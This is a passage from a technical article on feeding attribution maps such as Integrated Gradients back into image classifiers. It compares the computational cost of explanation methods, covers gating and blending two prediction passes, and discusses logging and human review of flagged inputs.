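| Softmax confidence, entropy or margin | 1 | 0 |
| GradTrust | 1 | Last layer only |
| Input gradient, Grad-CAM or LRP | 1 | 1 (partial for Grad-CAM) |
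| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 noisy copies | 51 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 51 | 50 |
| ABC using that Integrated Gradients map | 151 | 50 |
| VOICE | 1 | One per alternative class |
| Leave-one-out on a CIFAR image, by pixel | 1,025 | 0 |

A loop that predicts again needs at least part of another forward pass. A backward pass to the input takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, so Integrated Gradients takes about 20 times as much computation per image as an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble needs more training and memory, but it is a strong alternative to any explanation map that requires a lot of computation.

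Gating reduces the average computation by producing the map only for doubtful inputs, such as those with a small margin. If a pass takes 10 milliseconds, a full loop with Integrated Gradients takes about a second when the passes run one after another. Using it on 10% of inputs lowers the average to about 110 milliseconds. But the slowest answers still take a second, which may be too long for a vehicle or a robot. Running the steps in parallel shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation. A gate based on confidence also misses confident mistakes, including many that an attacker would try to cause.

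### Safeguards in deployment

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public documentation of a production system that uses attribution maps to change or reject its own predictions. The safeguards below are based on the experiments and arithmetic, not on operating experience.

A developer can limit how far feedback moves the output by mixing the two passes:

$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{first}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{second}}$$

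With $\lambda = 0.3$, no class probability can move by more than 0.3. The second pass also can't overturn an answer that leads every other class by more than $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, or 0.43. If the first pass gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the worst possible second pass changes them to 0.56 and 0.44. A faulty map therefore can't overturn a confident correct answer, but the second pass also can't correct a confident mistake.

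The system should also log the probabilities from both passes, the class explained, the heatmap, the action taken and the software versions. If it keeps only the final answer, nobody can tell later how many predictions the feedback corrected or made wrong. Storage needn't be a problem, since a 14 by 14 heatmap takes less than a kilobyte, compared with about 200 kilobytes for a full-resolution heatmap of a 224-pixel image. Reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged inputs, because the flag misses some errors.

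These records matter most when the two passes disagree. Agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right when both passes use the same weights, so sending only disagreements to a person can miss many errors. In the example with a 10% error rate, assuming correction never replaces one wrong answer with another, the passes disagree on 390 flagged images, and the second pass is right on 300 of them. They agree on the other 660, and 300 of those answers are wrong. Reviewing the disagreements takes about five reviews for each error avoided relative to automatic correction, while reviewing the agreements takes 2.4.

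At the 2% error rate, the order reverses because correction spoils more answers than it repairs, so disagreement between the passes is a better reason for review than agreement. A developer therefore has to base the rule on measured results and check it again when the inputs change. Until those results exist, the cautious choice is to send every flagged input to a reviewer, whether or not the passes agree. If no reviewer is available, the system can return the first answer and mark it as uncertain.
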